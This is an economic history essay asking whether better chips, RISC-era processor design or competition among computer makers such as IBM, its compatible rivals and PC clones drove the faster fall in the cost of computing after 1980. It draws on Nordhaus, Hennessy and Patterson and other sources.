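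In the 1980s better chips began to lead directly to faster computers. Moore had already pointed out in his 1965 article that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area, as long as the signals stay within a small region of the chip. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the rules for shrinking the MOS transistor, in which a voltage on an insulated electrode turns a current on and off. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes working transistors the group built with channels about one micrometre long, when production chips used lines of about five.

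Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage, to 0.7 of the old value:

- Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the area, so twice as many fit.
- Each one switches in 0.7 of the time, or about 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switching uses 0.7³ = 0.34 of the energy.

The power drawn by each square millimetre changes by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 0.34, or about 1, so the chip runs no hotter even though it performs nearly three times as many switchings per second. This is called Dennard scaling. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry never followed the rules completely. Still, designers could count on the benefits for about thirty years.

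Not every computer benefited from these improvements. Designers of large machines used bipolar transistors, an older type that drew more power and was harder to shrink. Makers of small computers often used CMOS, a form of MOS circuit that draws current mainly while switching. Factories could produce CMOS logic on the same lines as memory chips, so it improved along with them, whereas Dulberger found that the density of bipolar logic fell behind. Microprocessors also removed much of the wiring problem because signals inside the processor no longer had to leave the chip.

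Comparing machines of the same date shows the microprocessor's advantage, as it did for tubes over relays. In 1985 a unit of computation cost 1.19 cents on Digital's VAX 11/785, a minicomputer, and 0.036 cents on IBM's PC/AT, a ratio of 33. On purchase price alone the ratio is 15. Some of that gap reflects pricing and the VAX's extra equipment, but it is of the same order as the 28-fold disadvantage of relays in 1952. The microprocessor's advantage took longer to develop, however. On the Apple II of 1977, a unit cost 0.61 cents, about the same as on a large IBM 370/168-3.

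### Did chips speed up when computers did?

Price records for chips show no turning point in the early 1980s. The figures below are in current prices, and the last three rows come from Flamm's talk.

| Component | Years | Fall in price per year | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS memory chips | 1977–1982 | 37% | 58% |
| MOS memory chips | 1982–1988 | 29% | 40% |
| Main-memory chips (DRAM), per bit | 1971–1995 | 38% | 61% |
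| Microprocessors, per MIPS | 1971–1995 | 29% | 41% |
| Microprocessors, quality-adjusted | 1996–2000 | 60–68% | 150–210% |

Memory chips improved more slowly after 1982 than before. Flamm's quality-adjusted figures also show slower improvement in 1985–1994 than in 1975–1985, followed by a sharp acceleration around 1995. Nordhaus's 2007 estimates for computers show the opposite pattern, with faster growth from 1985 to 1995 than afterwards. Judged by chip prices alone, the component explanation misdates the speed-up by ten years or more.

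A processor's price per MIPS is a poor measure of how much it contributes to a computer's improvement. If the maker of a $3,000 personal computer replaces its $50 processor with a $300 one that runs 20 times as fast, the processor's price per MIPS improves only 3.3-fold. But the buyer now pays $3,250 for 20 times the work, an improvement of more than 18-fold that comes entirely from the new processor.

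Real chips behaved somewhat like this, as buyers kept paying similar amounts for much faster parts. The National Research Council's *Energy-Efficient Technologies for the Dismounted Soldier* (1997) reports that transistors per chip increased about 100 million-fold over nearly four decades, while the price range of chips hardly changed. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast* attributes virtually all of the fall in the price index for Intel's processors to better chips rather than to lower costs or thinner profit margins.

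Speed is therefore the better thing to measure, and personal computers in the March 2002 list allow a direct calculation. Between the IBM PC of 1981 and a Dell workstation of 2000, the purchase cost of a unit of computation fell about 22,000-fold. That is the product of three changes:

| Change, 1981 to 2000 | Factor | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster clock (4.77 MHz to 1,000 MHz) | 210 | 53% |
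| More work per tick of the clock | 44 | 38% |
| Lower real price of the machine | 2.4 | 9% |

The acceleration in clock speed also matches the 1985 break in Nordhaus's 2007 regression much better than any chip price does. Clock speed rose by only 6 percent a year between the IBM PC and the PC/AT, which he dates to 1985, and by 41 percent a year from then to 2000.

Shrinking transistors explain most of the rise in clock speed. If density doubles every two years entirely because transistors shrink, they become 19 percent faster each year under Dennard's rules. If it doubles every 18 months, they become 26 percent faster each year. Clock speeds in these machines rose 32 percent a year over the whole period, and the rest of the increase presumably came from designers dividing the work into shorter steps. On this estimate, faster transistors alone account for between a third and 44 percent of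 the total gain in performance per dollar.

That is the low estimate, because it leaves out the extra transistors. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply, up from 12 percent in the 2002 draft. He assumed that density doubles every 18 months, but Moore had said two years, which would make the gap wider. Computer power grew faster than chip density because density measures the number of transistors but not their speed. When both are counted, Dennard's rules imply that switchings per second from a given area of silicon grow 68 percent a year if density doubles every two years and 100 percent if it doubles every 18 months. Computer performance per dollar grew about 90 percent a year after 1980, which is between those two rates.

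So chips supplied enough switching capacity for most or all of the speed-up, provided that designers could turn the additional transistors into useful work. Flamm (2014), in *Causes and Economic Consequences of Diminishing Rates of Technical Innovation*, cites estimates that semiconductors accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the fall in quality-adjusted computer prices in the late 1990s. Credit is hardest to divide for the 44-fold rise in work per tick, which required both far more transistors than the 1981 processor had and the design work to use them.

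## Did better processor design cause the speed-up of the 1980s?

The best-known argument that better design caused the speed-up comes from John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on processor design. In its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, Hennessy and Patterson (2012) estimate that processor speed grew about 25 percent a year until 1986 and about 52 percent a year from then until 2003. In their view, chips improved fairly steadily throughout, but designers suddenly got much better at using them. By 2003 the fastest processors were about 25 times as fast as they would have been if growth had stayed at 25 percent a year.

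Patterson and Hennessy are not neutral on this question, because in the early 1980s their groups, at Berkeley and Stanford respectively, built the experimental chips that started the new style of design.

### What the designers changed

A processor's speed depends on its clock rate and on how many ticks, or cycles, of the clock each instruction takes:

speed = clock rate ÷ cycles per instruction

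If a processor runs at 20 million ticks a second (20 MHz) and needs five ticks for each instruction, it carries out 4 million instructions a second. A better design that needs only two ticks would carry out 10 million, with no improvement in the transistors.

Hennessy and Patterson's chart of processor speeds allows the same calculation for real machines. It lists speeds relative to the VAX-11/780, the one-MIPS standard, so dividing a machine's clock rate in MHz by that speed gives the number of clock ticks it needs for one VAX-sized instruction.

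| Machine | Year | Clock rate | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) | Ticks per VAX-sized instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | 1978 | 5 MHz | 1 | 5.0 |
| VAX 8700 | 1986 | 22 MHz | 5 | 4.4 |
| Sun-4/260 | 1987 | 16.7 MHz | 9 | 1.9 |
| HP 9000/750 | 1991 | 66 MHz | 51 | 1.3 |
| Pentium III PC | 2000 | 1,000 MHz | 1,779 | 0.56 |

Between 1978 and 1986 Digital made its VAX computers five times as fast, almost entirely by raising the clock rate. The Sun-4/260 had a slower clock than the VAX 8700 but was 1.8 times as fast, because it did the same work in fewer than half as many clock cycles.

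The Sun was a RISC (reduced instruction set computer) machine. Instruction sets had been growing for decades. A British machine of 1948 had seven instructions, while the VAX had hundreds, including one that evaluated a polynomial. The VAX carried out its complicated instructions by running small built-in programs, called microcode, which took many clock ticks.

Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, proposed a working definition of RISC with six features:

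- Instructions take a single tick.
- Only "load" and "store" instructions use main memory.
- Fixed circuits control the processor, without microcode.
- There are relatively few instructions.
- All instructions have the same format.
- The compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, does more of the work in advance.

Berkeley's first RISC chip had 31 instructions. Simple instructions do less, so a program needs more of them. In slides for a keynote talk, Patterson cites Dileep Bhandarkar and Douglas Clark's comparison of a RISC machine and a complex-instruction machine with similar hardware. The complex machine ran about three-quarters as many instructions but took about six times as many ticks for each. It needed about 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 times as many ticks, which Patterson rounds to a fourfold advantage for RISC. The study came from engineers at Digital,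 which made the VAX and had no reason to favor its rivals.

Simple instructions also suit pipelining, which means starting one instruction before the last has finished. Suppose each instruction goes through five stages of one clock tick each. If each instruction finishes before the next starts, 1,000 instructions take 5,000 ticks. If a new one starts on every tick, they take 1,004. Real programs gain less, because some instructions must wait for the results of others. Dividing the work into more and shorter stages also lets the clock run faster. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a study of 790 processors, reports that Intel's 386 of 1985 had a two-stage pipeline and a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages.

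A pipeline needs a new instruction on every tick, and main memory cannot deliver one that fast. Designers therefore added caches, small fast memories that hold recently used instructions and data. If main memory takes 20 ticks to respond, the cache takes one, and the cache holds the needed item 95 times out of 100, the average wait is about two ticks.

Even a perfect pipeline finishes only one instruction per tick. To do better, designers gave processors several sets of circuits that could work on different instructions at once. The Pentium III needed these to reach 0.56 ticks per instruction.

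### Why the ideas had to wait

All of these techniques existed before 1986. IBM built a pipeline into one of its System/360 mainframes in the 1960s. In the 1970s its 801 project, which grew out of John Cocke's work, combined simple instructions, separate caches for instructions and data, and a compiler that did much of the optimising.

Cheap computers could not use these ideas until enough transistors fitted on one chip. A cache on a separate chip is much less effective because of the delay between chips. By the 1980s a single chip had room for a full 32-bit processor and small caches. RISC designs made better use of the space because they needed no microcode and could use that area for a cache or registers (storage inside the processor).

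Software was the other obstacle. A program in machine instructions runs only on computers that share its instruction set, so a customer with years of such programs could not easily switch to a new design. Colwell and colleagues saw this as a serious weakness of RISC. Compilers and operating systems for the VAX already existed when Digital shrank it onto a chip, while a new RISC machine would start with none.

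This tie weakened as most programmers stopped writing machine instructions by hand and Unix, an operating system that could run on different types of computer, spread among manufacturers. A maker with a new instruction set could supply a compiler and a version of Unix, and its customers could then recompile their programs. Compilers also rarely used elaborate instructions. On the VAX, a fifth of the instructions accounted for 60 percent of the microcode but only 0.2 percent of the running time.

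### How much credit design deserves

The 25-fold advantage that Hennessy and Patterson calculate for 2003 assumes that performance would have grown 25 percent a year without the new ideas. That baseline is weak because their chart has only three machines before 1987, all VAX minicomputers, and follows the fastest microprocessors after that. Some of the change in slope therefore comes from switching to a different class of computer.

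The same chapter gives a better baseline. Microprocessors were already improving by about 35 percent a year before the new designs, because they benefited more directly from better chips. Against that rate, the advantage in 2003 is 7.5-fold rather than 25-fold. *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, the opening chapter of an earlier edition, also uses 35 percent as its baseline but puts the later growth at 58 percent a year, which gives a 15-fold advantage by 2001.

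Total speed rose 52 percent a year, or about 1,200-fold, in the 17 years to 2003. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.5-fold advantage is 28 percent of that gain and a 25-fold advantage is 45 percent.

Danowitz and colleagues estimated the split between faster transistors and better design without assuming a baseline. They used the switching time of a standard circuit in each generation of chips to work out how fast an old processor would run if a modern factory made it. Any remaining gain must come from design or software. By this method, faster transistors and better design contributed almost equally to the speed-up after the Intel 386, and design and software together made processors about a hundred times faster.

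The method probably understates design's contribution a little, because it assumes that the old processor's cache would quadruple in size with every doubling of its clock rate. It also errs in the other direction, because the share credited to design includes compiler improvements that may help a test program more than ordinary work. Scores on one test program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware, although this was after 2000.

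The hundredfold gain also needed many more transistors. By the end of the period, a processor had about 16,000 times as many. According to a rule of thumb from Fred Pollack, a designer at Intel, speed rises with the square root of the number of transistors a designer uses. The square root of 16,000 is about 126, which is close to the gain that Danowitz and colleagues credit to design. (Their own data show a weaker relationship, which would imply a gain of about 36-fold.) Another analyst could therefore credit much of the hundredfold gain to extra transistors rather than better design.

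The simpler instruction set probably gave a one-time gain. Colwell and colleagues had objected that RISC's supporters tested small programs and did not separate the effect of the instructions from that of other features, such as Berkeley's unusually large set of registers. Bhandarkar and Clark's comparison resolves much of that objection. But Intel later matched many of the RISC designs and kept its old instruction set by adding circuits that translated each complicated instruction into simple ones. By the late 1990s, these circuits took up a negligible share of the transistors. Pipelines, caches and parallel circuits mattered more in the long run, and RISC let designers put them on a chip sooner.

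Even a one-time fourfold gain, spread at a steady rate, would raise growth from 35 to 52 percent a year for nearly twelve years.

Some of the gain in personal computers was catching up with older minicomputers. The Pentium III did about nine times as much work per tick as the VAX-11/780, a 1978 minicomputer, and machines like it did 44 times as much as the IBM PC. The IBM PC therefore did only about a fifth as much per tick as the VAX, and roughly the first fivefold gain in later PCs brought them level with it. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different benchmarks.

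### Does the timing fit?

If better design caused the speed-up, growth should have changed when the new processors went on sale. *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily* (1995), from the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, plots RISC chips by date of first volume shipment, starting in 1986. That fits Nordhaus's 2007 regression, in which the strongest postwar break is in 1985.

The Berkeley and Stanford chips date from 1982 and 1983, and no one could buy a computer based on them for several years. If the cost of computing began to fall faster in 1980, as the March 2002 regression suggests, something else must have started the change. But that regression allowed the trend to change in 1980 and not in 1985, so it is weak evidence against a 1985 start.

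Other series for processor speed help to check the date. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, 2004) uses published results from the SPEC integer benchmarks. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) traces Intel and AMD back to the 1970s, and is the only one of these papers that compares the 1990s with the 1970s and 1980s. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) extends Pillai's Intel data to 2013, but begins in 1990.

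| Series | Processors | Before | Fast period | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and Patterson | VAX, then the fastest microprocessors | 25% to 1986 | 52%, 1986–2003 | 22% or less |
| Ekman and colleagues | SPEC integer results | – | Over 50%, 1985–1996 | 41%, 1996–2004 |
| Pillai | Intel | 28%, 1971–1989 | 50%, 1990–2000 | 23%, 2001–2008 |
| Pillai | AMD | 11%, 1971–1989 | 65%, 1990–2000 | 19%, 2001–2008 |
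| Byrne and colleagues | Intel desktop | – | 60%, 1990–2000 | 41%, 2000–2004; 29%, 2004–2013 |

All the series show fast growth in the early 1990s and slower growth after 2000, but they give different dates for the slowdown. Ekman and colleagues put it in 1996, the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) at about 2004, and The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) at about 2007. For Intel in the 1990s, Pillai gives a growth rate of 50 percent and the 2017 paper gives 60 percent. Pillai's figure may be a logarithmic rate, which would make it 65 percent in ordinary terms, but he does not say so.

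Pillai's periods seem to put the start of the speed-up in 1990, four or five years later than the design account does. But he chose the periods himself, and an average over 1971 to 1989 would not show faster growth in its last few years. Intel was also slower than the workstation makers to adopt the new ideas, so its speed-up could have come later than theirs.

Pillai's explanation is a more serious challenge. He credits the speed-up of the 1990s to the companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, which began delivering new generations of machinery more often. In his model, a processor's speed depends on the size of its transistors, their number, and how efficiently the design turns extra transistors into speed. If speed rises with the square root of the number of transistors, other things being equal, as Pollack's rule holds, then cutting the width of a transistor to 0.7 of its old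 value makes the processor 1/0.7², or about 2.04, times as fast.

Byrne and colleagues found that Intel took an average of 2.9 years for each such step before 1994 and 1.9 years afterwards. At that pace, speed would grow about 28 percent a year in the first period and 46 percent in the second. Intel's actual rates were 28 and 50 percent, so the model nearly matches them without any improvement in design quality.

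However, a change in the pace of equipment around 1990 or 1994 cannot explain a speed-up that began in 1985 or 1986. Ekman and colleagues also find that growth slowed after 1996, when new generations of chips were arriving fastest. Better equipment may still explain why Intel's chips improved so quickly in the 1990s.

One calculation suggests that the performance of cheap processors did not start growing faster in the mid-1980s. *CPU Performance*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, compares the 6502 chip of 1975, which the Apple II used, with Intel's Pentium of 1993. The Pentium was 1,290 times as fast, which means that speed doubled every 1.70 years, or grew 50 percent a year. With only two points, the calculation cannot show whether the growth rate changed in between, and it conflicts with Pillai's estimate of much slower growth for Intel up to 1989. For minicomputers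 and their successors, the same article compares the VAX-11/780 with a Digital machine of 1993 that was 111 times as fast. That is growth of 37 percent a year, about the average that would result from 25 percent a year until 1986 and 52 percent a year afterwards.

### Faster is not the same as cheaper

Even if better design caused all of the faster growth in processor speed, it would explain less than half of the speed-up in performance per dollar. In Nordhaus's 2007 regression, the logarithmic rate of improvement in performance per dollar rose by 0.527 at the 1985 break. Growth in processor speed rose from 25 to 52 percent a year, a logarithmic increase of 0.196, which is 37 percent of the rise Nordhaus found. With the better baseline of 35 percent, the share is 23 percent.

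The two series cover different machines, so these shares are rough, but much of the gain must have come from lower prices for a given speed. Cheap computers were catching up with expensive ones in speed. *CPU Performance* reports that the fastest minicomputer of 1978 was 20 times as fast as a personal computer, while the fastest of 1993 was less than twice as fast as a PC with a Pentium. The gap therefore shrank more than tenfold, which a chart of the fastest processors cannot show.

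The series also start too late to explain why computing improved more slowly in the 1960s or early 1970s than in the 1950s. Hennessy and Patterson's chart begins in 1978 and Pillai's data in 1971. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook does suggest a possible cause, a shortage of new design ideas, but its own figures don't support it. Hennessy and Patterson write that better components and better design both contributed during the first 25 years of electronic computers, and that designers relied mostly on better chips from about 1970. If new design ideas had dried up, performance should have grown more slowly in the 1970s, but it grew 25 to 30 percent a year, compared with about 25 percent a year in the first 25 years.

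## Did competition, or the lack of it, set the pace?

Better chips make a cheaper computer possible, but the maker decides when to sell it and at what price. Chips improved quickly in the 1970s while computers improved slowly, so perhaps the makers kept part of the gain. On this hypothesis, buyers got cheaper computing only when rivals forced prices down. IBM had few effective rivals in the 1960s and 1970s, before the personal computer opened the market to many firms.

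A high markup alone can't explain slow growth in computing per dollar. A maker that always charges twice its costs still passes on each improvement in full, because its prices fall in proportion to its costs. A markup slows growth only while it is rising. To cut growth from 50 to 30 percent a year for twenty years, the markup would have to grow more than 17-fold, which is (1.5/1.3) to the 20th power. No computer maker's markup grew that much. A lack of competition is more likely to have slowed growth by letting a firm take longer to bring out a better machine.

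### IBM and its customers

IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964. All its models ran the same programs, apart from a few special cases, so a customer who outgrew a small machine could move to a larger one and keep the software. The project eventually cost IBM more than $5 billion, and the Computer History Museum quotes a description of it as the largest privately financed commercial project ever.

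Compatibility also made it expensive for customers to leave IBM. Gunton (1979), in *The Changing Equipment Market*, a report for corporate computer managers, judged that customers had invested at least ten times as much in their own programs as in IBM's products. A company with a $1 million computer might have $10 million of programs. An incompatible machine priced 40 percent lower would save it $400,000, but rewriting even a tenth of the programs would cost $1 million.

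Rivals with incompatible machines therefore did best in niches. NCR's niche was banking and retailing, Honeywell and Univac's was the federal government, and Control Data's was science and engineering (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999, *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*).

Leases accounted for 70 percent of shipments of general-purpose computers in 1968 and 60 percent in 1978, according to figures that Gunton took from the minicomputer maker Data General. Leasing gave IBM a reason to improve its computers slowly. If it offered twice the power at the same rent, customers would return their old machines, and IBM would lose the rent on equipment that still worked. A company that had sold those machines would already have been paid for them.

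IBM charged as much as it thought the market would bear, timed new models to suit its revenue and factories, and sometimes sold a system with less capability than its technology allowed. Its high prices let competitors charge high prices too, an effect Gunton called IBM's "price umbrella". Univac's 1106 of 1969, for example, cost 3.2 cents per unit of computation in Nordhaus's March 2002 list, slightly more than IBM's 360/65 had cost four years earlier.

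Kenneth Knight and James Barr tested whether IBM's computers offered worse value than other companies' did. According to Sharpe (1969), in *The Economics of Computers*, they found no significant difference among machines introduced before mid-1963. A competitive market would produce this result, since no seller could charge more than the rest, but so would the umbrella, with every seller pricing up to IBM's level.

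### Grosch's law as a price list

Under Grosch's law, a computer at twice the price has four times the power. This relationship could reflect what machines cost to build, or only how makers chose to price them.

In Grosch's own version, from a 1953 paper quoted in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), doing a calculation ten times as cheaply means doing it a hundred times as fast. This agrees with the rule that power rises with the square of price, under which a machine with 100 times the power costs 10 times as much, so each calculation costs a tenth as much.

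Suppose a maker sells a computer for $1 million and develops one that is four times as fast but costs little more to build. It could sell the new one for $1.2 million, but if it used the law as a pricing policy, it would charge $2 million. Customers would still get twice as much computing for each dollar, so many would upgrade, and the maker's revenue from each of them would double.

Sharpe gives the standard rule for a seller that can set its own price:

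marginal cost ÷ price = 1 + 1/*e*

Here *e* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 4, the most profitable price is a third above marginal cost. If *e* is 2, it is twice marginal cost. Sharpe concluded that a computer's price was a fairly good measure of its value to the buyer but a poor measure of what it cost to make. He also reported a suggestion that Grosch's law held only because manufacturers used it to set prices.

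Grosch agreed in part. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, published in Computerwoche, he recalled drawing the line on scrap paper around 1950, using costs that were partly guesses. He wrote that it had fitted for decades, but "not entirely because it was used for pricing".

The System/360 allows an unusually clean test, because IBM designed the models as one family. Martin Solomon compared five of them on four tasks. His results, as Sharpe reports them, convert as follows:

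| Task | Power gained when the price doubles |
|---|---|
| Square roots | 4.3 times |
| Matrix multiplication | 4.1 times |
| Mixed scientific work | 3.0 times |
| Scanning records (commercial work) | 2.8 times |

Two of the tasks match Grosch's law closely, but one firm set all five prices, so the match can't separate engineering from policy.

The pattern had weakened by the 1980s. A federal court ruling, *Allen-Myland, Inc. v. Intern. Business Machines* (1988), lists IBM's 308X mainframes at 3 to 30 MIPS and $960,000 to $6.3 million. The top of the range cost 6.6 times as much as the bottom and had ten times the power. Grosch's law would predict 43 times the power, the square of the price ratio. Across this range, doubling the price bought about 2.3 times the power.

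Studies of the wider market also found that the law had weakened, but differed on how much. *Economies of scale in computing* found no advantage to size. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law held among machines of similar size but not between size groups. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the law no longer applied to minicomputers and that accounting for whether a machine was IBM or IBM-compatible improved the analysis. Prices therefore seem to have depended on which software a computer could run as well as on its power. According to The Shape of Code, the public data after Knight's studies are too sparse to settle whether large machines still had an advantage.

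### How fast IBM's large machines improved

If IBM held back, its machines should have improved more slowly than the market, and they did. In Nordhaus's March 2002 list, a unit of computation cost 2.96 cents on the 360/65 of 1965 and 0.63 cents on the 370/168-3 of 1975, including running costs. Computation per dollar therefore rose 4.7-fold, or about 17 percent a year. Using regressions, Nordhaus estimated growth across all machines over those years at about 30 percent a year in the March 2002 version and 44 percent in the 2007 version.

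The mixed performance scores discussed earlier hardly affect this result. By Moravec's formula, they are about three times too high for both machines, and the formula on its own gives a rate of 16 percent a year. The list also gives the 360/65 a 64-bit word and the 370/168-3 a 32-bit word, although both belonged to the same compatible family. Using 32 bits for both raises the rate to 21 percent.

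IBM's line had improved much faster before 1965. A unit of computation cost $1.26 on the IBM 7090 of 1959. If the 360/65 is scored by Moravec's formula, computation per dollar rose 57 percent a year between the two machines, or 46 percent with a 32-bit word. Both rates are far above the rate for the next ten years. The 360/65's published score gives a rate of 87 percent, but that score is a mixed one, while the 7090's is Moravec's own.

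This slowdown is consistent with IBM being in no hurry to improve its machines, but also with the engineering explanation that slow wiring between chips held back its large processors. Dominance alone can't be the cause, because IBM already dominated the market in 1959, when its machines were improving quickly.

### Rivals that ran IBM's software

From the late 1960s, American firms sold tape drives, disk drives and later memory that plugged into IBM computers. A February 1971 IBM report, quoted in ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*, predicted that IBM would lose memory customers because rival products were reliable and easy to connect and because the business was highly profitable. Some rivals offered System/360 owners disk drives as good as those IBM sold only with the newer System/370. Customers could then put off buying a 370, which gave IBM less control over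 when they upgraded.

Compatible processors followed in 1975. The best-known maker was Amdahl, whose founder, Gene Amdahl, had been a chief designer of the System/360. Amdahl's machines ran IBM's software, so customers could switch without rewriting their programs. Gunton reports that compatible makers typically undercut IBM by 30 to 40 percent on purchased equipment and 20 to 25 percent on leased equipment.

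IBM responded by moving some of its charges from memory to processors, where it had less competition, and then cut processor prices as well. The book chapter *Computer Price Wars* dates the change to 1977 and attributes it to the compatible makers. The largest cuts came with the 303X mainframes and the medium-sized 4300 series of 1979. Gunton wrote that price for performance had improved fourfold almost overnight, though some customers faced a two- or three-year wait for delivery.

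Nordhaus's list shows a smaller improvement. The IBM 370/138 of 1976 and the 4331 of 1979 have almost the same power, and the real price fell from $779,000 to $287,000. That is a 2.7-fold gain on purchase cost, or 40 percent a year, but only 19 percent a year with running costs included.

New competitors therefore pushed IBM's prices down, but the direct effect was limited. Matching a 40 percent discount in full improves performance per dollar 1.67-fold, which adds only about 5 percent a year over ten years. The timing of the cuts is also mixed evidence that competition set the pace. They came just before 1980, when progress speeds up in the March 2002 regression, but in the middle of 1975 to 1985, the slowest decade in the 2007 regression.

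### The antitrust case

The US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982. According to *IBM: Producer or Predator*, an article sympathetic to IBM in the magazine Reason, the plaintiffs in this and related private suits alleged that IBM had roughly 70 percent of the mainframe market and that its size, experience and sales force made competition unfairly difficult.

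Bresnahan and Greenstein describe two opposing explanations of IBM's position without choosing between them. Franklin Fisher, IBM's main economic witness, and his co-authors argued that IBM had won its position by innovating. On this view, large scale let IBM support its customers well, and the move from the System/360 to the 370 protected the money customers had spent on software. Critics such as Gerald Brock and Richard DeLamarter, who had worked on the government's side, pointed to barriers to entry and customers who could not leave.

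In IBM's defence, it spent $1.14 billion on research in the latest year for which Gunton had figures, or 6.3 percent of turnover. That was about nine times what Honeywell spent, and other mainframe makers spent a similar share of their turnover. Knight's records also show rapid progress between 1962 and 1966, when IBM led the market.

The critics' best evidence is how far IBM cut its prices once rivals with compatible products appeared. If its prices had been close to its costs, IBM would have had little room to cut them. However, cheaper parts explain some of the fall. Memory chip prices fell about 37 percent a year in the late 1970s, or fourfold over three years, though memory made up only part of a computer's cost.

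The lawsuit may have kept prices up. Gunton expected IBM to thin out its competitors but not drive them all out, because that would have strengthened the government's case. But the lawsuit also pushed prices down by protecting rivals. When outside suppliers tried to sell memory to customers of the British maker ICL, ICL fought them off by adding charges to the customers' other equipment. Gunton thought IBM would have faced immediate legal trouble if it had done the same.

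### A computer that others could copy

IBM built its 1981 personal computer largely from other firms' parts because it wanted a product quickly. Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft the operating system, and both could sell to anyone else. IBM also published the technical details. The main obstacle to copying the machine was a small built-in control program, which IBM owned. Compaq and others wrote their own programs that did the same job, and by the mid-1980s many companies were selling compatible machines.

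Compatibility had tied mainframe customers to IBM. A PC owner could change manufacturers and keep every program, so PC makers had to compete on price and speed. Intel and Microsoft now held the position that was hard to copy.

Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that competition between platforms mattered more than competition between firms. A platform is a set of compatible hardware and software that buyers and suppliers build around, such as the System/360 or the IBM PC. New platforms usually started with customers the old ones served badly, then moved into the old platforms' markets. At first the PC replaced only marginal uses of larger machines, such as word processing on minicomputers. Entry was easy. Steve Wozniak, for example, designed the Apple I in a few weeks.

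The change was gradual, and IBM kept some control of the PC for years. It owned 13 percent of Intel for a time and helped coordinate the introduction of the 80286 processor, which the PC/AT used. Bresnahan and Greenstein also argue that the older platforms did not collapse in the mid-1980s, even though several minicomputer makers got into financial trouble then. Competition between platforms therefore seems to have come too late to start the speed-up in 1980 or 1985. Competition among clone makers fits 1985 better.

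Sales volumes grew as well. By Data General's figures, microcomputer shipments were worth only $100 million in 1978, compared with $14 billion for general-purpose computers. If a computer costs $50 million to design, that adds $50,000 to the cost of each machine when 1,000 are sold, but $10 when five million are. This saving isn't strictly an effect of competition, since a single firm selling millions of machines would also get it, but low clone prices helped to create the volume.

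### Did prices fall faster where rivals entered?

The table follows several product lines in Nordhaus's March 2002 list. Growth is in performance per dollar.

| Machines compared | Years | Rivals | Growth per year, purchase cost only | Growth per year, with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 360/65 to 370/168-3 | 1965–1975 | Few, mostly incompatible | 17% | 17% |
| IBM 370/138 to 4331 | 1976–1979 | Compatible makers | 40% | 19% |
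| Data General Nova to Eclipse | 1969–1975 | Many | −2% | 14% |
| Digital PDP-11/20 to PDP-11/34 | 1970–1976 | Many | 10% | 4% |
| IBM PC to PC/AT | 1981–1985 | Clones appearing | 28% | 29% |
| IBM PC/AT to Dell Pentium PC | 1985–1993 | Many clones | 95% | 90% |

The personal-computer rows support the hypothesis that competition set the pace. While IBM led the market, its PCs improved more slowly than the market average, and the PC/XT of 1983 offered almost no more computation per dollar than the original PC. The rate of improvement then tripled as clones spread. But processors also began to improve faster at about the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

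Comparing the prices of an IBM PC and a later clone gives a rough idea of how much of the faster growth came from clones charging less. IBM sold the PC/XT for $5,000 in 1983. Two years later, the Leading Edge clone had about the same power and cost $2,000. That is a 2.5-fold gain in power per dollar, or a logarithmic rate of 0.092 a year if spread over ten years. It would account for about a sixth of the increase in growth at the 1985 break in Nordhaus's 2007 regression. This overstates the effect of clone pricing, because parts also got cheaper in those two years.

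Competition may have had a larger effect by making firms adopt new chips sooner. Copeland and Shapiro, in *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, compared makers of IBM-compatible PCs, who competed directly, with Apple, which had its platform to itself. The PC makers adopted new technology more often, replaced their models sooner and cut prices faster over each model's life. In their economic model, competition was the main influence on how quickly firms adopted new technology.

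A steep fall in each model's price doesn't necessarily mean a faster long-run trend, because each new model may start at a high price. In Nordhaus's list, computing power per dollar, with running costs included, grew 72 percent a year from the first Macintosh of 1984 to the Power Macintosh 7100 of 1994, and 80 percent a year from the IBM PC/AT of 1985 to an AT&T Globalyst of 1994. Apple nearly kept up even though it had no clone makers to contend with in those years. It still had to compete with PCs for customers, and it could buy fast processors from outside suppliers.

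Minicomputers are the hardest case for the hypothesis to explain. Digital, Data General, Hewlett-Packard and others sold their machines outright instead of leasing them, and Gunton describes their prices as highly competitive. Their combined shipments grew from $150 million in 1968 to $3.5 billion in 1978. Yet the table shows slow improvement in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1976, the listed speed of Digital's PDP-11 rose only from 225,000 to 228,000 additions a second, though its memory quadrupled and its real price fell by about a quarter.

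Minicomputers had improved faster earlier. From the PDP-8 of 1965 to the PDP-11/20 of 1970, computation per dollar rose tenfold, or 59 percent a year, though the two machines' performance scores come from different formulas and the later price is doubtful. Companies may also have competed on equipment other than processors. By 1979, Digital earned only about 30 percent of its revenue from processors and more than that from terminals and other equipment. New features can also be a form of progress, and Greenstein notes in *From Superminis to Supercomputers* that prices may or may not reflect them.

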